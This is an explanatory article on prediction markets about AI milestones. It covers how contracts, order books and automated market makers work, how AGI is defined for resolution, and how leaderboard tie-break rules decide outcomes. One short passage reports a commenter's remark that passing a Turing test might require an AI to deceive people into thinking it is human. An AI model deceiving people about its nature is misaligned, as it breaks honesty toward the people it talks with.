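# Resolution rules and sustained-price measurement in prediction markets on AI milestones

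## How a prediction market on an AI milestone works

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. A YES contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A NO contract pays if the event does not happen. These contracts cover elections, sports, and AI milestones, such as whether a company will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as a person across intellectual work), whether a given lab will top a ranking of models, or whether an AI will solve a famous mathematical problem by some date. The price is what a YES contract costs as a share of its payout, and most people read it as a probability, so 40 cents on the dollar means a 40% chance.

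Four sites matter most for AI milestones. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain, both use real money. Manifold uses play money. Metaculus collects forecasts without running a market, but people often quote its forecasts next to market prices.

*SoK*, a survey of how blockchain prediction markets work (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), distinguishes a contract of this kind from a bet with a bookmaker. The contract has a set payout and a price that varies, while a bookmaker's customer pays a set stake for a payout that depends on the odds at that moment. All YES contracts in a market are therefore identical, and a holder can sell one to anyone before the event.

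### From listing to payout

A contract starts as a set of written rules, which a US exchange usually submits to the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), by self-certification. According to InGame, the exchange may list the contract unless the CFTC objects before the stated date, although the CFTC has not technically approved it. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) records that Kalshi certified "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" on 5 January 2024. In July 2026, CFTC staff cautioned exchanges about broad templates that cover many possible contracts in one filing, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026).

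Kalshi's *TOPAI* sets the terms for contracts on which organization will lead Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of language models. Kalshi checks the ranking every day at 10:00 AM Eastern time. A YES contract pays $1.00 if the organization holds first place at any check before the end date, and a tie for first does not count. Trading stops at the first 10:00 AM after a success or, if there is none, the night before the end date.

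One contract partway through its term is Polymarket's on whether an AI would win a gold medal in 2026 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students. The rules, as reprinted in Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, set a window from 1 January to 31 December. They also name a resolution source, which is the page, body or person whose statement settles the question. For this contract, the sources are the websites of two AI mathematics challenges.

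In June 2026 one trader bought 30 YES contracts at 81 cents while another bought 30 NO contracts at 19 cents, according to the trade log in Struct's *ai wins imo gold medal in 2026*. Together they paid $30 before fees, which is the amount 30 winning contracts pay out.

| Position | Paid | Result if an AI wins gold | Result if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 YES at 81¢ | $24.30 | $5.70 profit | $24.30 loss |
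| 30 NO at 19¢ | $5.88 | $5.88 loss | $24.12 profit |

(Thirty NO contracts at 19 cents come to $5.70. The other 18 cents looks like a trading fee, which Polymarket phased in over the first months of 2026.)

Both traders could reasonably expect a profit. If the chance of YES is p and the price is c, a YES buyer expects to make p − c per contract, before fees. Someone who put the chance of a gold medal at 90% expected to make 9 cents on each 81-cent contract. At an estimate of 70%, a NO contract was worth 30 cents and could be bought for 19. Neither side expects a profit when the price equals the probability, which is the basic argument for reading the price as a probability.

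Traders can sell their contracts before the result is known. A day before that trade, another trader had bought 99.37 YES contracts at 70 cents each, for $70.40 including what appears to be a fee. Selling them at 81 cents would have brought in about $80.50, a gain of roughly $10, if there were enough buyers at that price.

The last step is resolution, the decision on which outcome happened. Depending on the site, the exchange, token holders voting, or the person who wrote the question makes this decision. In a filing with the CFTC, Kalshi says that trading closes, the exchange determines the outcome, and the holders on one side receive a fixed amount while the other side gets nothing. By then the price has usually moved most of the way to its final value. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2025 last traded at 0.1 cents for YES and 99.9 cents for NO, according to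 Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025*. One holder sold 1,750 YES contracts for $1.75.

Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, sorted trades from November 2022 to April 2026 into ten price bands and compared what buyers paid with what the contracts later returned. The average gap stayed under one cent in every band. Contracts that cost 85.2 cents on average, for example, returned 86.2. This is good evidence that prices can be read as probabilities on Polymarket as a whole, but much weaker evidence for AI milestones. Of the roughly one million ordinary yes-or-no markets in the archive, fewer than 4,000 concern science and technology, and sports and crypto make up most of the rest. A single price can also differ from the probability, for instance because money in a long-dated contract earns nothing until the contract resolves.

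### Where the displayed number comes from

Kalshi and Polymarket match traders with each other through an order book, a public list of unfilled offers. A bid is an offer to buy at a stated price, an ask is an offer to sell at one, and the spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the best YES bid is 71 cents, for 75,000 contracts, and the best YES ask is 74 cents, for 5,010. The same orders also set the NO prices. One YES and one NO together always pay $1, so the 71-cent bid for YES is also an offer to sell NO at 29 cents, and the 74-cent ask for YES is also a bid of 26 cents for NO.

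A new market has no price until two orders match. On Polymarket, someone might bid 60 cents for YES while someone else bids 40 cents for NO. The two bids add up to a dollar, so the site takes the dollar and issues one contract of each kind.

The site decides how to calculate the probability at the top of a market's page. Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook* explains that Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, the page shows 37%, although anyone buying immediately pays 40 cents and anyone selling immediately gets 34. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, the page shows the price of the last trade, however old. The displayed figure can therefore jump without a new trade. If the 40-cent seller withdraws and the next ask is 46 cents, the spread widens to 12 cents and the display switches from 37% to the last trade price.

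Different measures of a contract's price can disagree even when the spread is narrow. In sample data from Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books*, one contract has a midpoint of 8.5 cents and a last trade at 9 cents. The outcome of a bet on whether that contract would reach 9% would depend on which figure the bettors had agreed to use.

On Manifold, traders stake mana, a play currency that they cannot convert to cash. An order there goes first to any limit orders, which are standing offers at a set price, and then to an automated market maker, Manifold explains in its FAQ. The automated market maker is a program that trades with all comers out of a pool of contracts. If the pool holds y YES and n NO contracts, the simplest version sets the probability at

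P = n / (y + n)

and keeps the product y × n constant through every trade. Manifold's *Maniswap* works through a tiny pool of 3 YES and 2 NO, which gives a probability of 2/5, or 40%. A trader spends $1 on YES. The program turns the dollar into one YES and one NO and adds both to the pool, which now holds 4 and 3. It then hands over enough YES contracts to bring the product back to 6. That takes 2 contracts, leaving 2 YES and 3 NO, and the probability is now 60%.

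One dollar moved the figure by 20 points because the pool was so small. In a pool of 300 YES and 200 NO, the same dollar would move it from 40% to about 40.2%. Two Manifold markets that both show 60% may therefore have very different amounts of conviction behind them. (For yes-or-no markets since March 2022 Manifold has used a weighted version of the formula, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, with weights that come from the probability the creator picks at the start.)

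Metaculus users enter probabilities, and the site combines them into a community prediction, which is the median of the forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus "is not a prediction market", according to its *Less Noise, More Truth*, because forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. No one trades at the community prediction, so there is no bid, ask or spread.

The community prediction also moves for reasons that a price would not. In an example from the Metaculus FAQ, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Metaculus also excludes bots from the community prediction by default and hides it for a while after a question opens, so that early forecasts do not sway later ones.

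Two more quantities, volume and open interest, describe the activity behind a price. Volume is the total that people have traded. Open interest is the number or value of contracts that people still hold and that haven't settled. Suppose one person buys 100 YES contracts while another buys 100 NO. Counting each match once, volume is 100 contracts and open interest is 100 pairs. If the YES holder then sells to a third person, volume rises to 200 and open interest stays at 100. If the third person and the NO holder then both sell all their contracts, the site cancels the pairs and returns the dollars, so volume rises to 300 and open interest falls to zero.

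Volume only ever grows, so a market with a large volume may be one that almost everyone has left. The figure also depends on which records are counted. Qin and Yang put the nominal volume in their Polymarket archive at $60.9 billion, and at $28.6 billion once they drop the records in which the platform's own routing addresses appear as the trader.

### Markets on events and markets on forecasts

Every contract described so far is a first-order market, meaning that it resolves on an event in the world. A second-order market resolves on the price or forecast shown by another market, poll or forecasting site. The market or forecast it depends on is its reference market.

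Kalshi's OpenAI question is first-order because its payout depends on an event outside the market. One version pays if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained AGI. It stood at 44% in about April 2026, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page in a trading app that carries the market. A hypothetical contract that paid if the price of Kalshi's contract was 60 cents or more at noon Eastern time on 1 March 2027 would be second-order, because its payout would depend on another contract's price.

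Either contract can resolve YES while the other resolves NO. OpenAI might announce AGI in 2029, long after the second contract had resolved NO. Or excited headlines in February 2027 might push the first contract's price to 65 cents, and OpenAI might never announce AGI. A trader who expected the excitement but not the announcement could sensibly hold NO on the first contract and YES on the second. So a price of 50% on the second contract is an estimate of where other traders' opinion will stand on a certain day, and quoting it as the chance of AGI would be a mistake.

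The second-order contract pays out almost three years before the first one has to. But it has a weakness that the first lacks, because anyone with enough money can trade in the reference market and move the price that decides the payout.

### What the author has to decide

Writing a first-order market requires three choices, and a second-order market adds two more. Their order matters because each choice depends on the ones before it.

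Kalshi has a contract on the next Millennium Prize, a $1 million award that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for each of seven problems. The contract pays only when the institute officially announces an award. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, and that volunteers who maintain the proof-checking software Lean confirmed the proof. But the institute is withholding the money until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* listed the "before 2027" version of the contract at 3% in about June 2026. Someone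 who bought that version because they foresaw the proof could still lose their whole stake.

Next, the market's creator has to say which systems and results qualify. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, which stood at 31% in about July 2025, refers in its background text to "a single AI system producing a formally accepted proof". Reasonable people could disagree about whether a proof by Claude and a human mathematician fits that description, so the creator should settle the question before anyone trades.

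The market also needs someone to decide whether the milestone has been reached. Who that should be depends on the first two choices, because some milestones have an obvious authority and others have none. For example, OpenAI can settle whether it has made an announcement, but it is much less clear who could settle whether the announcement was true.

Anyone writing a second-order contract, which resolves on the prices of other markets, must also choose those reference markets, and inherits every decision made in writing them. For example, a contract on the price of Kalshi's Millennium Prize market measures opinion about the Clay Institute's committee work, even if the contract's title is about AI.

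The last part is the price rule, which converts the reference market's changing price into a YES or a NO. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the reference market spends six days of a week at 55% and one day at 62%. A snapshot rule uses the price at one stated moment, so the result depends on which day the author picked. A touch rule gives YES because the price needs to reach the threshold only once. A streak rule that requires three consecutive days at or above 60% gives NO. A time-weighted average price (TWAP), which weights each price by how long it lasted, also gives NO because the average is (6 × 55 + 1 × 62) / 7 = 56%.

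## Choosing what counts as the milestone

People who trade on AGI do not agree on what it is. Asked on an August 2026 earnings call about the race to build AGI, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said the industry had not settled what intelligence is, let alone how to measure AGI, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese news report. A contract cannot resolve on a concept this loosely defined, so its writer has to choose a checkable outcome to stand in for AGI.

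Question writers have used company announcements, bundles of tests, composite scores, and votes or personal judgements as stand-ins for the milestone. In figures from 2025 and 2026, estimates of the chance of "AGI" before 2030 range from about a third to about three quarters, depending on the stand-in.

### A company's announcement

Kalshi's OpenAI contract resolves YES if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, and Solflare lists OpenAI as the only resolution source. According to the rules on Struct, Polymarket's 2025 contract also accepted an announcement from "an official representative of the company" and allowed "a consensus of credible reporting" as a second resolution source. Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* was looser still, because a claim by a top executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman, was enough.

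If Altman had remarked on a podcast in 2025 that OpenAI had built AGI, the Manifold market would almost certainly have resolved YES. On Polymarket, traders would have argued about whether a podcast remark is an announcement, and a day of newspaper headlines might have decided the question. On Kalshi, the outcome would have depended on whether a remark by the chief executive counts as an announcement by OpenAI, which Kalshi's one-sentence rule is too short to settle.

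Kalshi worded its contract on any company achieving AGI much more carefully. The rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* require an explicit statement that the company has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Statements about "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI" systems do not qualify. The company must be either publicly traded or a private company with a verifiable identity and coverage in at least two of the listed news sources. The announcement must come after Kalshi issued the market.

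Some of Huang's statements are good test cases for this wording. On the August call he said that for many tasks "we" can claim to have achieved AGI, 新智元 reports. In early September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was responding to news that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model on Nvidia chips, according to Duprey (2026) in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted the post as his second declaration of the year.

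The September post should not count, because Huang did not say that Nvidia had achieved AGI, and a supplier cannot make OpenAI's announcement for it. The August remark is harder to judge because a chief executive made it on an official call and it contains "we", "achieved" and "AGI". But "for many tasks" limits the claim, and "we" could mean the whole industry. NO is the better reading, though a YES holder would have an argument, because Kalshi's exclusions cover a hedged noun ("AGI-like") but not a limit on scope like Huang's. An extra clause could fix this by requiring that the company claim AGI for its own system and not limit the claim to certain tasks.

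Even a well-worded announcement contract measures what a company chooses to say, and companies have reasons to speak early or late. In the comments on Manifold's 2025 market, one trader noted that OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI, a condition in its dealings with Microsoft. Another replied that the market only required OpenAI to claim it had AGI. *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* (Miller, April 2026) reported that the two companies' AGI agreement had ended. If so, the consequences of announcing AGI changed for OpenAI even though its models' capabilities did not.

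OpenAI's plan to go public in 2027 may instead encourage it to declare AGI. 新智元 argues that Altman has to declare AGI before the listing, and reports that he gave the end of 2026 as his date. Traders in these contracts are therefore partly forecasting when a company will list its shares. The any-company contract can also be triggered by a small startup that has a little press coverage and issues a press release, perhaps only to get attention.

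### A bundle of tests

Metaculus has two questions that avoid relying on company claims by listing tests a system must pass. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, set the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020, and about 1,700 people had forecast on it by late October 2025. The harder one drops "weakly" from the title. Each question lists four tests, and a single system must pass all four.

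| Area | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-only Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% on average across the subjects of MMLU |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages | 90% of APPS interview-level problems solved on the first try |
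| Acting in an environment | All 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |

A Turing test is a conversation in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask questions chosen to expose the machine. Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves through common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and APPS is a collection of programming problems. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, led the teams that made both.

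The system must also be "unified". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the Metaculus criteria, explains that for the harder question the system must be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. The requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs joined together, which was easier to tell apart from a single system in 2020. Nvidia recently gave the model Claude Opus 5 a persistent memory and a supervising program that steers it away from dead ends, without changing the model's weights. 新智元 reports that its score on a set of puzzle games rose from about 30% to 100%, although the test's creator objected that these were only the public demonstration games. It is unclear under the Metaculus wording whether such a package is one system or several.

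The harder question resolves if someone demonstrates a system that meets every item, if a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it would, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it does.

Metaculus has changed this question's criteria at least once. The older text, which the Manifold market reproduces, required at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that only the average remained by 26 February 2026. A system that scores 91% in 56 subjects and 60% in the last would average (56 × 91 + 60) / 57 = 90.5%, so it would fail the old version and pass the new one. The edit is sensible because the answer keys for some subjects contain many errors, and a system that answered correctly would lose marks there. But the Manifold market is supposed to resolve by "the same criteria"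 as Metaculus, and it still displays the old ones. Anyone who copies another site's question should state whether later edits carry over.

#### How a missing test keeps a question open

A bundled milestone is reached only when its last item is met, and some items are delayed for reasons unrelated to AI capability. The Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, is defunct. The SAT item allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, and developers who train on much of the public internet have almost certainly exceeded that. Making the model more capable doesn't help meet this condition, which concerns how the developer built it. Researchers have largely moved on from Atari games, so a lab has little to gain from running the Montezuma's Revenge test. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) still listed the weakly general forecast as pending on 4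 September 2026.

The delay between a system becoming capable and the question resolving can be long. Suppose a capable system exists and there is a 30% chance each year that someone runs the test needed to resolve the question. The chance that the question is still open after two years is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and the average wait is 1 / 0.3, or a little over three years. A forecast that the question will resolve in 2033 could then reflect a belief that the capability will exist in 2030.

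The harder question's date rule softens this somewhat. The question resolves to the day the successful system and its capabilities became public, not the day of the test, so a test in 2030 could yield an answer of 2027. But labs retire models quickly, and if the testers use a 2030 model instead of the 2027 one, the answer is 2030. A developer could also avoid the wait by vouching for its system, but few developers have a reason to make a formal statement about their system's ability with model cars.

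A commenter on another Manifold market pointed out that requiring an AI to pass the Turing test might amount to requiring that it behave badly, since a well-behaved AI would not deceive people into thinking it was human. The market's creator suggested that the human participants could pretend to be machines, which would make "are you human?" a useless question. The creator also proposed editing the humans' replies and adding delays to hide differences in typing. The commenter answered that nobody would ever run such a test, and preferred to drop the requirement. Safety training causes a similar difficulty, since a judge can identify most chatbots by asking for something they refuse to provide.

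Bundles can also resolve too early. Apart from the model car, most of the items are short tasks, and a system might pass them all yet fail to stay on track through a job that takes a month. In April 2026, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the harder question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. Only seven people had traded in it, so the figure is weak evidence.

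### A composite score

With a composite score, a system can make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another, within limits. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The definition divides cognition into ten categories, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth up to 10 points out of a total of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 58. The definition deliberately excludes physical skills, so it has no equivalent of the task of assembling a model Ferrari.

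Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* resolves YES for a given year if a system with a score above 95 reaches customers before that year begins. The original researchers or a third party with a credibly comparable method can do the scoring, and someone must announce the score within six months of release. The creator clarified in October 2025 that "by 2027" means before 2027, so a release on 1 July 2027 would count for 2028 but not 2027.

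The threshold is stricter than it looks. If xᵢ is the share of the available points that a system earns in category i, the condition is

10 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) > 95

A system with perfect scores in nine categories has 90 points and needs more than 5 from the tenth. It therefore has to earn more than half the points in every category, and barely more than half is enough in one category only if the other nine are perfect. The first models scored were close to zero on long-term memory storage, which means continuing to learn new information and keep it. A system with that gap cannot exceed about 90, however good it is at mathematics.

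This may be why traders doubted a simple extrapolation. The score rose by 31 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). At that pace it would pass 95 in the summer of 2028, but in December 2025 traders put the chance of success before 2029 at only 30%.

Scoring is the weak point in practice. The definition is a collection of tasks that, in its creators' words, "can be manually assessed by anyone", and two careful assessors could easily arrive at 94 and 96. Under the six-month limit, a system that deserves a score of 97 does not count if it goes on sale in January 2028 and its first credible score appears in August. The limit also delays a NO resolution, because a model released in the last week of December could still receive its score the following June.

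### A vote or a judgement

Some markets base the milestone on people's opinions instead of a definition of AGI. In 2024, Manifold users could vote in a monthly poll on whether "weak AGI" already existed. The poll did not define AGI, except that a weak system did not need to be able to manipulate physical objects. The milestone is the first month in which YES votes outnumber NO votes. One market would resolve YES only if a second monthly poll, on superintelligence, reached its own YES majority within about six months of that milestone. When the market opened, a third of respondents thought weak AGI existed, and the market creator's trendline projected a majority in February 2025.

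The creator defended the poll as more scientific than criteria that one person picks arbitrarily. No obsolete test can hold up a poll, but its outcome depends on who votes. If 100 people vote and split 33 to 67, the result flips if 18 people in the majority change their minds, and it could also flip if a different crowd votes the next month. Respondents who hold contracts can also vote for the outcome that pays them. The meaning of "AGI" may also shift as AI improves, because people who once thought a feat would require AGI often stop thinking so once a machine has done it.

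The creator of the Manifold market with the Turing test dispute had noticed this happening to their own views, and chose to judge the outcome personally. The market's standard is a "drop-in remote worker", an idea from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Roughly, it must commonly make sense to use the AI in place of a person for a remote job. An AI that is slower and more expensive than a human worker does not count, but a slower one that is cheap enough might. Company claims are not enough, and the creator promised to "err on the side of disbelieving" them.

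This is probably closer to what most people mean by AGI than a model car or a press release. It was also unfinished, and the creator told people not to trade until the list of clarifications was longer. One large gap was the share of remote jobs the AI must be able to do, since it might master cheap, low-skilled work years before the rest. The creator suggested the median college-educated native speaker in a rich country as the benchmark. A commenter posted a more detailed list, drafted with the model Claude 3.7, that included a 90% success rate and competence in at least three kinds of office work. The creator wondered whether they could avoid so much detail by checking whether employers hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI.

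A buyer in such a market is forecasting one person's future opinion. In this case that person, the market's creator, was also trading in it. The creator disclosed this and offered to let someone else decide if a dispute came down to a judgement call.

### How much of a price gap the definition explains

In late 2025, markets on two of these definitions had nearly the same price with an end-of-2026 deadline. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI during 2026 at 11% to 15%. In December 2025, the Manifold market on the Hendrycks score stood at 12% for a release before 2027.

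Similar prices don't show that the two definitions pick out the same event. With the announcement at 13% and the score at 12%, the chance that exactly one happens could be anywhere from 1% (13 − 12), if the events overlap as much as they can, to 25% (13 + 12), if they never happen together. For example, OpenAI could announce AGI with a model that scores 80, or a rival could release one that scores 96 while OpenAI makes no announcement.

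The two Metaculus questions allow a cleaner comparison because the site, the method and the day are the same. In late October 2025 the community prediction was 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, a gap of more than five and a half years, according to the page for Anthony's question. The groups of forecasters are not identical, but the different items in the two bundles probably account for most of the gap.

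For a deadline at the start of 2030 there are figures for all but the votes and judgements, although their dates differ.

| Milestone | Site | Date of figure | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | mid-2025 | about 75% |
| General AI | Metaculus | late October 2025 | about 32% |
| Hendrycks score above 95 | Manifold | December 2025 | 44% |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi | 3 April 2026 | 44% |
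| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi | 8 June 2026 | 71% |

(The Metaculus rows are estimates. For weakly general AI, Metaculus showed that a quarter of the probability lay after 4 December 2029. For general AI, the forecast put 25% before 13 October 2028 and 50% before June 2033, and the 32% comes from drawing a straight line between those points.)

The two Kalshi rows are the easiest to reconcile. Nearly any OpenAI announcement would also satisfy the any-company contract, so the 27-point gap should equal the chance that another company makes the claim and OpenAI does not. The OpenAI contract's price implies a 56% chance that OpenAI makes no claim. In those cases, the chance that another company makes one is 27 / 56, or 48%, which is believable given how little a startup needs to do. The broader definition can therefore explain the whole gap, but the prices are nine weeks apart, which prevents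 a firmer conclusion. If the OpenAI contract had risen to 55% by June, other companies would account for only 16 points.

The widest recent gap is the 39 points between general AI and an announcement by any company. Some of it reflects the seven months between the two figures. By 15 March 2026 the community prediction for general AI had moved from June 2033 to September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Moving the whole forecast nine months earlier adds about 4 points to the chance before 2030. That leaves some 35 points for the definitions, for later news and for differences between the sites, and the definitions probably have the largest share. A company can announce AGI in an afternoon, while the other milestone needs a robot that builds model cars. (The forecast is jumpy, though. It stood at April 2033 on 26 February, only 17 days before the March figure.)

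The 12-point gap between general AI and the Hendrycks score deserves less weight because only eleven people had traded in the Manifold market. The model car requirement could explain the gap.

Sometimes the broader question gets the lower forecast. In late October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim AGI before the end of the year. At that rate, the chance over twelve months would be about 6%. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance for OpenAI alone at 11% to 15% for 2026. The Metaculus question covered more companies, so its figure should have been higher. Traders may have expected claims to become more likely in 2026, or they may have overpriced an exciting long shot.

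### Do forecasters answer the headline or the criteria?

All of these comparisons assume that people forecast what the criteria describe, but critics of the Metaculus questions suspect that many users read "general AI" in the title and enter a date based on their own idea of AGI. They consider a community prediction of 2027 for the weakly general question unreasonable if the criteria are read literally, because no leading lab is likely to train a model on fewer than ten SAT exams, or to build one that will say anything a Turing test judge asks of it.

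Metaculus scores its users against the resolution criteria, so reading them carelessly hurts a user's track record. A mismatch between the criteria and somebody's notion of AGI also doesn't prove that forecasters are careless, since the term covers several different ideas and any precise question will miss some of them.

At least some traders appear to read the resolution criteria. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader who had just staked 500 mana on NO gave Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement as the reasons. The community prediction for weakly general AI has also moved later while AI has improved. According to Metaculus data, it went from 2026 in February 2025 to February 2027 by the middle of that year and October 2027 by late October. This is what one would expect if forecasters saw the capabilities arriving but nobody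 running the tests. It is not conclusive, because the date for general AI also moved later during 2025, which suggests that some people had become less optimistic about AI overall.

Another Metaculus question helps test whether forecasters considered the detailed criteria. In late October 2025, its forecasters expected 32.8 months to pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Added to the October 2027 forecast for weakly general AI, that puts superintelligence in the summer of 2030, three years before the community prediction for general AI. This order conflicts with the questions' titles, since a superintelligence should be at least as general as a general AI. It is possible under the criteria because a superintelligence with no robot body still could not assemble a Ferrari, the second item on the general AI question's list. The forecasts therefore give some reason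 to think that people answering that question had taken the second item into account. However, medians do not add up exactly, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,800 for general AI.

The critics' case is stronger for the weakly general question. The SAT condition was as hard to satisfy in 2025 as it is now, and a 2027 date makes sense only if forecasters expected whoever resolves the question to overlook that condition. That may be a reasonable expectation, but it would mean that the community prediction partly measures how lenient forecasters expect the judging to be.

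Putting the trigger in a market's title can reduce the problem. Kalshi did this when it filed its OpenAI contract with the CFTC as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Solflare shows traders the same kind of contract under the heading "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", and someone who reads only that would be pricing the achievement of AGI rather than OpenAI's claim to have achieved it.

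## Deciding which systems and scores qualify

Many AI markets are resolved using a leaderboard or a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). The market's creator has to specify which number counts, when to read it, and which AI systems qualify.

### Finding the winner on a leaderboard

Polymarket's monthly "best AI model" market depends on Chatbot Arena, which now goes by the name Arena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site had collected more than 3.5 million of these votes by 23 July 2026, according to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), and it converts them into a score for each model. Under the usual formula for such scores, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of the votes between them:

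1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Small details in the rules can decide which lab wins when the leaders' scores are close. In mid-May 2026 the top four US labs were within about 25 points of each other, according to the page for Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes. MUFG adds that the gap between first and tenth place is often statistically insignificant.

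Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* reprints the rules for October 2025. The winner was the company that owned the model with the highest "Arena Score" on the text leaderboard, with style control off, at 12:00 PM Eastern time on 31 October. Google won, and the market's trading volume was $4.7 million.

The rules have to name the table because Arena has several. For example, Polymarket's *Which company has the best math AI model end of June?* applies much the same rules to the "Math" table. A company can also be a favorite on one leaderboard and have little chance on another. 吳's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave OpenAI less than a 1% chance of having October's best model, against 70% for Google and 23% for Anthropic. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that in August, a panel of eight experts gave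 OpenAI a 36.7% chance, slightly ahead of Anthropic, of leading LiveBench's "Coding Average" at the end of the year. That leaderboard scores models on programming tasks, and Kalshi has a market on it.

Style control is a statistical adjustment meant to remove the effect of voters' preference for long, heavily formatted answers. The leaderboard applies it by default, as the rules in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* show, but Polymarket's main series uses the table without it. Accrue's market belongs to a sister series that uses the default. Anyone who opens the leaderboard to see who is winning may therefore be looking at the wrong ranking for the main series.

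A date without a clear time can also cause disputes. Manifold's *What organization will top the LLM*, a market on the same leaderboard, was to resolve at midnight New York time on 31 December 2025, which could mean the start or the end of that day. Kalshi's LiveBench market uses 10:00 AM Eastern time on 31 December 2026 and ignores later revisions of the leaderboard. The Polymarket rules don't exclude later revisions, so if Arena corrected a faulty score an hour after the check, traders could argue about which score counts.

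### How a new tie-break can change the winner

Under the October 2025 rules, a tie on score went to the company whose name came first alphabetically. The April 2026 rules in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of April?* specified the "Score" column of the overall text table but kept the same tie-break. The April market drew $20.9 million in trading.

The rules changed more for May. Under Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of May?*, the company with the best figure in the "Rank" column wins. If companies tie on rank, the higher score wins, "including any underlying, unrounded, granular values". Alphabetical order breaks the tie only if the unrounded scores are also equal.

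Models' ranks can differ from their order by score because of statistical error. *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, relies on the "Rank (UB)" column, where UB stands for upper bound. This column accounts for the uncertainty in each score. Each model has a range in which its true score probably lies, and its rank is one plus the number of models whose ranges lie entirely above its own.

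Suppose three invented companies lead the table at noon on the day of the check, and the rank column works this way.

| Company | Score shown | Unrounded score | Range | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1500 | 1499.6 | 1494.6 to 1504.6 | 1 |
| Maple | 1493 | 1493.0 | 1484.0 to 1502.0 | 1 |
| Willow | 1500 | 1500.4 | 1496.4 to 1504.4 | 1 |

Under the October 2025 rules, Alder and Willow tie at 1500, and Alder wins because its name comes first alphabetically. Under the May 2026 rules, all three companies tie on rank, so the unrounded score breaks the tie and Willow wins. Its 0.8-point lead means voters would prefer its model to Alder's about 50.1% of the time.

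Switching from score to rank doesn't change which model comes first here. No model's range can lie entirely above the range of the model with the highest score, so that model always ranks first and then wins the tie-break. Using unrounded scores does change the winner.

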